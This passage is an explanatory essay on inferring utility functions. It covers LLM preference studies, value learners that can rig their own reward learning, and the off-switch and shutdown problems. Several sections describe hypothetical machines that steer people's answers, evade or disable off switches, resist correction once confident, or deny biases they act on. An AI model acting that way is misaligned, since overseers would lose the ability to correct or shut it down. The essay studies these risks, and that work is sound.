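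As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a range of utilities for each option instead of a single number. They tested this on a dataset in which some people judged which of two chatbot answers was more helpful, and others judged which was less harmful. In models trained on one kind of judgement, the text of the answers accounted for 89% of the variation in estimated utility for helpfulness and 77% for harmlessness. In a model trained on both kinds, the text accounted for only 53%, a sign that something unrecorded was affecting the judgements.

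The combined data also produced a function that followed neither instruction. Given prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, a standard model trained on helpfulness rated the harmful answer higher 52% of the time, compared with 4% for one trained on harmlessness and 25% for one trained on both. In one version of the new method, choosing by the low end of the estimated range cut the rate from 32% to 13%. A wide range is a useful sign that a single number would obscure a disagreement, but it doesn't show what the disagreement is about.

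### Utilities ascribed to language models

The question takes a new form with language models, because researchers can ask them thousands of questions and also inspect and alter their workings. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. The pairs were drawn from 500 possible outcomes, including receiving a kayak, a fall in global poverty and an asteroid impact. The researchers asked most questions ten times and presented each pair in both orders.

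They then fitted a version of Thurstone's model, in which the utility of each outcome $x$ varies around an average $m_x$. The probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

$$P(x\text{ over }y)=\Phi\left(\frac{m_x-m_y}{s}\right)$$

Here $s$ measures how much the two utilities vary ($s^2$ is the sum of their variances), and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when the averages are the same. Larger models fitted this formula better, and their choices were more consistent. For the largest, less than 1% of sets of three outcomes produced a cycle, compared with the 25% expected if a coin toss decided each pair.

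Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models. Consistency alone is weak evidence for this. The models learned from text by many people, most of whom would agree that an asteroid impact is worse than getting a kayak. A program that repeated the common view would rarely contradict itself, even if that view affected nothing else it did. Larger models also had utilities more similar to one another, which Mazeika and colleagues think may be because the models were trained on overlapping data.

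Four further kinds of evidence would help show whether an inferred utility function measures something or only summarizes the data: whether it predicts new kinds of choice, whether different methods agree, whether it stays stable when nothing relevant changes, and what happens when the supposed cause is altered. Mazeika and colleagues have some evidence of each kind.

### Predicting new kinds of choice

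An analyst can fit many functions to past choices, and the more flexible the function, the less we learn from a good fit. We learn more if utilities inferred from one kind of question also predict answers to another kind. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to compare gambles, and checked whether the utility of each gamble was close to the average utility of its prizes. The gap was smaller in larger models, including when the question did not state the probabilities. For instance, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was close to an average over the possible candidates. The results without stated probabilities make it less likely that the models were merely doing textbook arithmetic.

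They also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire in a museum, and compared each answer with the utilities the model had assigned to the possible answers. The largest models named the outcome with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. The utilities therefore have some predictive value outside the "A or B" format, although even these models often chose something else.

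Success of this kind is evidence that the utility function captures a general pattern and doesn't only describe past answers. It doesn't rule out an "as if" account, because Friedman and Savage also expected their billiards formulas to predict new shots. It also can't rule out the perverse planner from the previous section, who pursues the opposite utilities badly and makes all the same choices.

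Failed predictions can also be hard to interpret. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) examined whether a few cultural attitudes are enough to predict the rest. They asked models to answer a survey as people from 65 countries would, and grouped the countries by the models' answers. Groupings based on only one or two of the survey's six dimensions resembled the grouping based on all six little better than chance. But the same was true of real survey data from those countries. It may be hard to predict people's attitudes on one subject from their attitudes on another, even if they have values on both.

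### Agreement between methods

If two thermometers that work on different principles show the same temperature, we have better reason to think they measure something real. Preference reversals are a failure of this kind of agreement, and so is the difference between the standard gamble and visual analogue scale results in the study of prenatal testing.

In Mazeika and colleagues' results with gambles, two ways of measuring the distance in utility between outcomes agree to some extent. The fitted formula calculates this distance from how often a model chooses each outcome. Gambles provide a second measure, since an outcome halfway between two others in utility should be as good as a gamble with an even chance of each. The two measures didn't mathematically have to agree, because someone could choose very consistently between outcomes even if the difference hardly matters to her.

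The methods gave very different results about the value of human lives. From forced choices, Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Khan and colleagues asked the same model about the same 11 countries, but used a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle. It chose "no preference" for every pair. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, it again favoured some countries over others.

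Khan and colleagues think that the forced-choice question created much of the apparent ranking. Their view has some support, since even an indifferent person will give an answer when forced to choose. But a habit of picking one letter can't explain the ranking by itself. Mazeika and colleagues found that models with no clear preference tended to pick the same letter each time, whichever outcome it stood for. They asked each question in both orders, which turned this habit into an even split. If GPT-4o had only been picking the first letter, its estimated values for the countries would have been equal.

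The neutral answers could also be the misleading ones. Developers train models to give answers that people approve of, and a model may have learned to say that all lives are equal without treating them equally in its other choices. Mazeika and colleagues say that a model may deny such a bias when asked directly, even though its pattern of choices reveals one. Neither survey involves a decision about actual lives, so to decide between these explanations, we would need to know how the model allocates something of value.

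The ratio of ten to one also sounds more extreme than the choices behind it may have been. Mazeika and colleagues assumed that the utility of saving $N$ lives in country $X$ is

$$U_X(N)=a_X\ln N+b_X$$

Suppose $a$ is the same for both countries and the denominator in Thurstone's formula is 1. One Japanese life then has the same utility as ten American lives if $b$ is higher for Japan by $a\ln 10$, or about $2.3a$. If $a$ is 1, the model would choose one Japanese life over one American life 99% of the time. If $a$ is 0.1, it would do so only 59% of the time, and it would choose saving ten Americans over saving one just as often. An exchange rate of ten can therefore come from a strong response to nationality or a weak response to the number of lives saved.

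Even perfect agreement between the two surveys would not prove that a utility function underlies the answers, because both ask for opinions in words and could share a bias. Agreement between methods that have little in common, such as survey answers and decisions in a long task, would be stronger evidence.

### Stability when nothing relevant changes

A measurement should not depend on details unrelated to what it measures. Khan and colleagues varied such details in 180 survey questions, reversing the order of the possible answers or asking for a number instead of the full answer. All five models they tested changed their answers significantly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the shifts were often larger than 0.114, the standard deviation between the answers of people in different countries.

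They found similar problems with an indirect test. Models compared versions of job applicants' cover letters that expressed different cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. For several of these values, the results depended on whether the model had to explain its reasons before giving a rating, and on whether it played a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach.

Mazeika and colleagues, however, found that the utilities they obtained under different conditions were highly correlated. They translated the questions into seven languages, added typos, changed the labels of the options and placed the questions after long passages about software. In GPT-4o and its smaller version, the outcomes kept roughly the same relative values.

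These results may be compatible. When outcomes range from a kayak to an asteroid impact, the correlation will be high as long as the large differences persist, even if similar outcomes swap ranks. Raising every utility by the same amount also leaves the correlation unchanged. Khan and colleagues looked at shifts in individual answers about subjects on which people reasonably disagree. The studies suggest that the models had stable views on large differences but unstable ones on many finer questions. Both studies used models from 2024 or earlier, so newer models may be more or less stable.

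We also have to decide which changes are irrelevant, which is partly a judgement about values. Khan and colleagues think that a career coach and a hiring manager should agree on what makes a good letter, but someone could argue that the two have different interests. The mug experiment involves the same judgement. If losing a mug really is worse than not gaining one, the sellers and the choosers valued different things, so they did not contradict each other.

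Stability also doesn't show that an answer expresses a value. A model that always picks "A" is stable if we never change the order of the options, and the patient who follows a rule against all operations is stable whatever we change. The test can rule out particular explanations, one for each detail we vary.

### Changing the supposed cause

Realists about utility hold that utilities help explain choices. If they do, changing whatever a utility function measures should change choices predictably. Researchers can rarely test this on people, but they can test it on a language model by retraining it or changing its internal calculations.

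Before making any changes to the models, Mazeika and colleagues predicted an outcome's utility from a weighted sum of the numbers a model computes while processing a description of that outcome. In larger models, these predictions were nearly as accurate as the utilities fitted directly to choices. This shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it to choose. A model trained on many reports of disasters may represent that people regard an asteroid impact as bad, just as it represents that asteroids are made of rock.

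They then retrained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to give the same answers as a simulated citizens' assembly. Another model played the citizens, using profiles drawn from American census data. On questions outside the training set, the small model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. On open questions, it named the outcome with the highest utility 30.0% of the time, down from 36.6%.

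The second result bears more directly on our question. If the retraining had affected only the answers to forced choices, the model's open answers should have kept following its old utilities and matched the new ones less often. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the model still largely used its utilities. But the model already matched the assembly on 73.2% of questions before the retraining, so the old and new utilities presumably agreed on many outcomes, and some of its open answers would have fitted both. The training also changed the network as a whole rather than a separate part that stored utilities. A more precise experiment would alter only the internal numbers from which an outcome's utility can be predicted and check whether forced choices, gambles and open answers all shifted by the expected amounts.

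If they did, we would have good reason to think that the estimate tracked a cause of the model's choices. We would still not know whether the model valued this cause in any sense that gives others a reason to respect it. Our patient refuses surgery because he recoils at the word "death" on the consent form. He might accept the operation if the hospital reworded the form, and we could measure the strength of this reaction by trying different wordings. The reaction affects his choices, but the doctor may have good reason not to count it among the things the patient cares about.

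## What happens when an agent acts while still learning the utility function?

Rewording a consent form may change a patient's decision, so whoever words the questions has some control over the evidence about what the patient wants. An analyst who only reports utilities has little reason to exploit this, but a doctor has to act on the answer, and some answers are easier to satisfy than others. Whether that gives the doctor a reason to steer the patient depends on what the estimate of the patient's utilities refers to.

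### A question with only one answer

Suppose the patient is awake. Partial recovery is equally likely to be worth 0.9 or 0.4 to him, and surgery is worth 0.7 either way. If the doctor asks a neutral question, the patient will correctly say which value is true. If the doctor first describes at length how people die in surgery, the patient will say 0.9 regardless.

The doctor could define the value of partial recovery as whatever the patient says it is. The leading question then guarantees that medication is worth 0.9. The neutral question is worth 0.8, as it was when the doctor could wait and ask, so the leading question is better.

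The doctor could instead treat the answer as evidence about something that was true before the conversation. The patient answers the leading question in the same way under both hypotheses, so by Bayes' theorem the probability of the first hypothesis stays at

$$\frac{0.5\times 1}{0.5\times 1+0.5\times 1}=0.5$$

Surgery is still the best treatment, at 0.7, and the neutral question is better.

| How the doctor treats the answer | Leading question | Neutral question |
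|---|---|---|
| As a definition | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| As evidence | 0.7 | 0.8 |

If there is a fact about what the patient values, a doctor harms him by asking the leading question and believing the answer. The patient gets medication, which is worth only 0.65 on average.

Both ways of treating the answer fit the same formula. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed agents called value learners, which maximise a utility function that they do not know at the start. Their designers must specify what counts as evidence about it. A value learner considers each history $h$ that might follow an action $a$, where a history is the full record of what the agent does and observes. It then weights every candidate utility function by its probability given that history:

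$$V(a)=\sum_h P(h\mid a)\sum_j P(u_j\mid h)\,u_j(h)$$

The formula does not specify how to obtain $P(u_j\mid h)$. If the designers stipulated that the first candidate has probability 1 whenever the patient says 0.9, the agent would ask the leading question. If they instead derived the probabilities from hypotheses about how the patient responds to each kind of question, the agent would ask neutrally.

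An agent can also undervalue learning. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, describes agents that judge their future choices by their present estimates. A doctor who made this mistake would value medication at 0.65 even if the patient says 0.9. Asking would then seem worth 0.5 × 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.675, less than the 0.7 from operating immediately. The value learner's formula avoids the mistake if it values each treatment using the probabilities the agent will have after hearing the answer. Armstrong says that some papers, including Dewey's, mix the two calculations.

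To rule out steering, Armstrong proposes a condition called conservation of expected ethics. For every candidate and every action, the probability that the agent expects the candidate to have later must equal its probability now:

$$E\big[P(u_j\mid h)\,\big|\,a\big]=P(u_j)$$

A neutral question meets the condition because it is equally likely to move the probability of the first hypothesis from 0.5 to 1 or to 0. The leading question, when treated as a definition, always moves it from 0.5 to 1.

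### Rigging and influence

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, studied agents that learn a reward function while already acting on it. In their main example, a child is unsure whether to become a banker or a doctor and will adopt whichever career the first parent she asks recommends. A banker's reward function would give her 10, and a doctor's only 1, because success in banking is easier. Her power over the result depends on what the parents would say:

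| What the parents would say | What her choice of parent affects | Learning process |
|---|---|---|
| They agree, and each career is equally likely | Nothing | Uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently | The answer, but not its odds | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother is certain to say banking and the father medicine | The answer and its odds | Riggable |

A learning process is uninfluenceable if the environment determines how likely each reward function is to be correct, and the agent only finds out which environment it is in. Formally, there must be probabilities $P(R\mid\mu)$ for each reward function $R$ in each environment $\mu$, such that after every complete history

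$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h)$$

A process is unriggable if the agent's policy $\pi$ makes no difference to the average reward function it expects to end up with. From any point onwards, this sum must be the same for every policy:

$$\sum_h P(h\mid\pi)\sum_R P(R\mid h)\,R$$

When the parents answer independently, the sum is halfway between the two reward functions whichever parent the child asks, so she cannot rig the result. But no fact about her environment settles which career is right. Suppose the mother would say banking and the father would say medicine. If asking her mother would make the child certain that banking is right, then banking must be right. But asking her father would make her just as certain of medicine, so medicine must be right too.

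An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. In another example, a coin toss decides which side an agent plays at chess, and the agent will want that side to win. Before the toss, it can arrange to want the other side to win instead. Either way, it has an even chance of wanting white to win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will make the arrangement, because losing at chess is much easier than winning. Armstrong's earlier paper had already required conservation of expected ethics to hold given any fact, which excludes this case because, given that the coin lands heads, the arrangement changes the probability that the agent will want white to win from 1 to 0.

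Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. They also prove a partial converse: for any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one that leads to the same best behaviour, if we allow a large enough set of possible environments. This gives the agent's estimate something to refer to, but doesn't guarantee that it is the right thing. For the child whose parents answer independently, the construction uses a reward function equal to one and a half times the banker's minus half the doctor's when both parents would say banking. We can therefore describe her as learning a fact, but not one that anybody would have thought relevant to her career.

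Another of their theorems concerns agents that act against every reward function they might adopt. Suppose that asking the mother lowers the child's reward by 1 whichever career she ends up in, and that the mother is certain to say banking and the father medicine. Asking the father is better under both reward functions, but the child asks the mother because she would get 10 − 1 = 9 from banking and only 1 from medicine. An agent that maximises the value of its learning process never does this if the process is unriggable, but for every riggable process, there is some relabelling of the reward functions under which the agent does.

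They also simulated the child as a program moving on a small grid. Money lies one step north and a stethoscope one step south, and each step carries a penalty of 0.1. The father stands one step west and the mother two steps east. The mother's answer counts as correct, but the standard program adopts the answer of whichever parent it asks first. A second program pursues what the mother would say if asked.

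| Parents' answers | Standard program | Its own estimate | Its score by the mother's answer | Second program's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banking, father medicine | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both medicine | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent | Asks the father, who is closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first two cases, both programs can predict what the parents would say. The standard program still walks to the mother for an answer, or avoids one that would lower its reward, because only an answer it has received changes its reward function.

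The second program illustrates a general remedy. If we tell an agent to maximise the reward function that someone will write in an envelope in an hour, it can write its own. It gains nothing by doing so if we instead tell it to maximise the function that would have been in the envelope if we had never switched it on. Similarly, if we told the doctor to act on what the patient would have said in answer to a neutral question, asking a leading question would be pointless. But somebody has to decide which question is neutral and whether the patient's hypothetical answer is the right target. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that an uninfluenceable process requires people to settle a great deal in advance. A process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

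### Why an uncertain machine might defer

Designers who expect to make mistakes want to be able to correct a machine after they switch it on. A machine that treats corrections as evidence about what its designers want has a reason to accept them. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists this approach alongside two others, which make the machine indifferent to shutdown or have it act as though nobody will ever shut it down.

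Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues developed the approach in what researchers now call assistance games. A person and a machine both aim to maximise the person's utility, but only the person knows her utility function, and the machine has to learn it from what she does. In a simple case, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyse, the machine has a plan of uncertain value $U$ to her. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the plan and let her decide whether to switch it off. A rational person will allow the plan if $U$ is positive and switch the machine off if it is negative. Compared with the better of the other two options, deferring to her therefore gains

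$$\Delta=E[\max(U,0)]-\max(E[U],0)$$

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the machine thinks that the plan might be good or bad.

Suppose a hospital robot proposes medication, and the patient gets surgery if he rejects it. Compared with surgery, medication is worth 0.2 more under the first hypothesis and 0.3 less under the second. If the hypotheses are equally likely and the patient accepts medication only under the first, deferring to him is worth 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Without his consent, medication is worth −0.05 on average and surgery is worth 0. Deferring therefore gains 0.1 over the better of these, the same amount the doctor gained by asking him. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their result is an instance of the value of information. The patient's veto is useful because it depends on what he values. If he decided by tossing a coin, the robot would have no reason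 to defer.

A robot that is certain what a person wants gains nothing by deferring to him if he is rational, and loses by deferring if he might make a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the decision whether to defer as a comparison between the robot's confidence in its own choice and its confidence in the person's.

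Let $q$ be the probability that the patient makes the right decision under either hypothesis. At even odds, deferring to him is worth $0.5\,q\times 0.2-0.5\,(1-q)\times 0.3$, which is positive if $q$ is above 60%. If the robot is 95% confident of the first hypothesis, giving him medication without asking is worth 0.95 × 0.2 − 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.175, and deferring is better only if $q$ is above about 93%. As the robot becomes more confident, it will therefore override some patients it would have deferred to before, even if they are just as reliable.

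For the machine to have an incentive to defer, the person must also know something that the machine does not. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), each of them sees only part of the situation, and a machine that sees everything the person sees has no incentive to defer. The paper also shows that giving the person more information, or the machine less, can make the machine defer less. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a machine in an assistance game will shut down when an attentive person would ask it to, if four conditions hold. Two of these are that the person never asks for an unnecessary shutdown and that the machine knows what the person has observed.

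### When the machine has learned enough

The machine has less reason to defer as it learns. Let $p$ be the probability of the first hypothesis. When $p$ is at least 60%, the doctor or robot would choose medication without asking, so the patient's answer matters only if the second hypothesis is true. In that case the answer improves the result from 0.4 to 0.7, so asking is worth $0.3(1-p)$. This is 0.015 at 95% confidence, compared with 0.1 at even odds. Waiting for the patient to wake is worth a risk of death of up to 12.5% at even odds, but only about 1.7% at 95% confidence.

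None of this is a mistake if the probabilities are reasonable. But *Problem of fully updated deference*, a page on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, argues that it prevents uncertainty from serving as a safeguard. In the page's example, a machine with three candidate utility functions starts to act on the first, then sees its programmers reaching for the off switch. It infers that the first candidate is wrong and that the other two are equally likely. No outcome does well on both, so a compromise would be worth 0.5 on whichever is right. The programmers know which is right and would achieve 0.7 without the machine, so letting them switch it off is better than compromising. But the machine could instead evade the switch, study people until it knows which candidate is right, and then achieve 0.9. If it expects this to work, it has a reason to resist shutdown even while still uncertain.

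Giving the machine uncertainty that no observation can resolve would not prevent this. The machine defers to people only because it believes they act on the right utility function, and if they do, it can learn the function by watching them. If it can learn nothing from their behaviour about which function is right, it has no reason to defer. It will then maximise a fixed average of the candidate functions, like the agent whose utility function depended on a destroyed coin.

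Yudkowsky uses the term "ideal target" for the utility function that an uncertain agent would arrive at if it considered all possible evidence. If some uncertainty would remain, we can treat the average of the remaining candidate utility functions as the target. The ideal target depends on the candidates the agent starts with and its rules for interpreting evidence, and it may be quite different from what people want.

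Suppose the hospital robot takes the patient's reactions to consent forms at face value. Each time he refuses a form because of the word "death", the robot becomes more confident that partial recovery is worth 0.9 to him, although in calm reflection he puts it at 0.4. Its ideal target is 0.9. If his family ask the hospital to change how the robot interprets his refusals, the robot has a reason to resist, because judged by its current rule, the change would make it pursue the wrong utilities. Arbital concludes that a sufficiently intelligent machine can predict where its learning will lead, so it will be about as willing to accept correction as a machine that had the same ideal target as a fixed utility function from the start.

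### When the starting assumptions are wrong

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how a small programming error can remove a machine's incentive to obey. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games.) In one example, a machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. A person who knows the risky action's value advises the machine. One machine in ten has a sign error in its reward function, so it values the bad result at 54 instead of −50. It takes the risky action whatever the person says, because both 2 and 54 are more than 1. The result is therefore −50 in 5% of all cases, which contributes −2.5 to the person's expected value. Since no result is worth more than 2, her expected value is negative whatever advice she gives.

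An off switch does not help if the machine decides whether to obey it, because the faulty machine also regards shutting down as worse than going on. If its designers have programmed it to obey a shutdown order unconditionally, the person can recommend the safe action and shut the machine down if it starts the risky one. She then gets 1 in 90% of cases and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.9. But if the machine can keep the order from reaching it, the faulty version will do so. We could give it as much reward for shutting down as it expects from carrying on, but then even a trivial benefit from avoiding the switch, such as reusing the switch's parts, would be enough to make the machine avoid it.

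The faulty machine is uncertain about the person's values and knows that her advice is informative, but it goes wrong because it interprets everything it learns through a reward function with the wrong sign. As Carey explains, the earlier theorems do not apply, because they assume the machine's probabilities are correct given what it has observed.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) imagines a machine that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour but is unsure which colour that is. The machine has a reason to ask people about colours, but if each of its candidate utility functions favours paperclips, nothing it hears will persuade it that nobody wants them. CHAI is the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the Berkeley research group led by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch game paper.

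### Could every candidate be wrong?

Defenders of assistance games can answer that a machine which has really learned what people want has no need to defer, just as the doctor need not keep asking a patient who has given a clear and considered answer. Arbital agrees that if we knew how to specify starting assumptions that would lead a machine to our values, we could let it learn and then act. The disagreement is about whether we should rely on getting those assumptions right, since people want an off switch mainly in case the assumptions are wrong. Carey thinks it is unrealistic to expect a complete set of probabilities and reward functions without errors, and would rather depend on one small component that engineers can verify.

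The value of asking also depends on the stakes. Asking the patient is worth little at 95% confidence partly because a mistake loses only 0.3 units of utility. If a mistake would lose 100, asking would be worth 1 even at 99% confidence, so a machine that keeps some doubt has a strong reason to consult people before doing anything drastic. But a machine can consult people without leaving them in control. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that if a machine can get the same information elsewhere, it may prefer to disable its off switch, then learn, then decide.

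A more promising reply is to give the machine some doubt about its whole set of candidates. Suppose the doctor is sure that the second hypothesis is false but thinks there is a 10% chance that the first is false too, and that the patient cares about something nobody has considered. To include this possibility in the average, we would have to assign utilities to the treatments under it, which would make it a third candidate. But the doctor can act on it without knowing those utilities, as long as she believes that the patient would then choose better for himself, by 0.5 on average. Letting the patient decide then gains 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. If he would mistakenly reject medication one time in ten when the first hypothesis is true, letting him decide also loses 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.018. The gain is larger than the loss, so the doctor should defer.

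This argument works as long as the doctor expects the patient's judgement to be better than the doctor's own in the unforeseen cases. But if the patient objects, the doctor can ask why, add his reasons to the list of hypotheses and become confident again. Arbital raises the same difficulty for machines. An agent could update on the fact that people are trying to shut it down, and then trust its revised opinion. To keep deferring, it would have to believe that its reasoning will reach the wrong answer even after taking their objection into account. The page compares this to a puzzle called Death in Damascus, in which a reliable predictor tells you that whichever of two cities you choose will be the wrong one. It suggests the comparison as a direction for research and does not offer a solution.

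Such lasting doubt has some justification. More data of the same kind will not correct a wrong choice model, so a machine should not become certain of its conclusions merely because it has a lot of data. But it would also need grounds for thinking that people's interventions are more reliable than its own conclusions, and designers could get that assumption wrong too. Designers would still gain something if this assumption is easier to get right than a complete account of human values.

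Deference could also come from training rather than from uncertainty about the utility function. *The Veto Variable* describes a proposal by the AI researcher Paul Christiano to reward deference in training and penalise attempts to avoid shutdown, which might produce a stable disposition to accept correction. The paper also cites work by Smitha Milli and colleagues showing that when people are not perfectly rational, a machine with a good model of their preferences can serve them better than one that follows their instructions literally.

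### People who make mistakes or cannot compare their options

How much a machine should trust people's decisions depends on why those decisions vary. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, study this in a version of the off-switch game where the person first sends the machine a record of her choices. The machine uses the record to estimate her utilities. It then acts, does nothing or defers. They assume that it aims only to maximise her utility, that it updates its probabilities by Bayes' theorem, and that it knows the form and size of her random errors. If she makes such errors, they call her boundedly rational. Their first result covers four cases:

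| | Machine certain of her utilities | Machine uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Rational person | Deferring is as good as the best alternative | Deferring is always best |
| Boundedly rational person | Deferring is never best | Deferring may be best, depending on the numbers |

Uncertainty is necessary but not sufficient for a machine to prefer deferring to a fallible person. In 1,000 simulations, a machine that learned a single best estimate from 30 noisy choices never deferred. Even a rough measure of uncertainty was better than none. If communication itself lowers utility, a machine that is certain will not defer even to a rational person, because it expects to learn nothing from the answer.

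Their second result concerns people who cannot compare some of their options. Suppose a rational patient cares about survival and independence but has no settled way to trade one against the other. Treatment A scores 0.3 higher than treatment B on survival and 0.2 lower on independence. If a questionnaire forces him to choose, he gives survival a weight $w$ and independence $1-w$, and $w$ changes from one occasion to the next. He picks A when $0.3w-0.2(1-w)$ is positive, that is, when $w$ is above 0.4. If $w$ is normally distributed with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, he picks A about 84% of the time.

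A machine that assumes he has a single utility function will treat the other 16% as mistakes. If it is also certain of that function, the first result implies that it will not defer to him. But he has made no mistakes, because neither treatment is better for him in both respects. Benavoli and colleagues argue that the usual method of training language models on forced choices between two answers has this flaw.

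Their solution is to let people say that they cannot compare two options, and to have the machine learn several utility functions for one person. The machine then rejects an action only if another is better according to all of them. They prove that, under this rule, no action beats deferring to a rational person, whether or not the machine is certain of her utilities. This is weaker than the first result for an uncertain machine, because the rule does not choose between incomparable options, so the machine may not defer even when nothing beats deferring. If the person also makes random errors and the machine is certain of her utilities, another action always beats deferring.

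Benavoli and colleagues accept that these guarantees can fail if the person and the machine have different beliefs about the world. The two may then disagree about what to do even if they want the same outcomes.

For shutdown itself, they propose a rule that does not rely on uncertainty. The machine compares options by obedience first and considers everything else only to break ties. A finite bonus for obeying would not guarantee obedience. If the bonus is 10 and the machine could gain 3 from each task it would finish by ignoring the order, it will obey with three tasks left but not with four. A larger bonus only raises the number of tasks it takes for the machine to disobey, and an infinite one would make all the ways of obeying equally good, so the machine could not choose between them. The proposed rule gives up the continuity axiom of expected utility theory, because no amount of success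 at other tasks can make up for disobedience.

Rules that take priority over everything else cause trouble when results are uncertain. A machine that put "do not kill" first could never drive a car, because driving always carries some risk of a fatal accident. Benavoli and colleagues think a shutdown order is easier to handle, since its meaning is clear and people can prepare for the consequences, as a pilot does who takes over from an autopilot. Their model does not cover decisions that unfold over time, and they note that a machine might accept a loss now to manipulate its off switch later. Carey's faulty machine exploits that kind of opportunity by avoiding any position where an order could reach it.

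Their rule also forbids a machine from causing its own shutdown when it has been told to stay on. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the corresponding requirement from its definition of the problem, because people may want a machine to encourage them to shut it down if its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe. The paper also makes the duty to shut down depend on the circumstances, which would allow the self-driving car to ignore the toddler and still obey an engineer.
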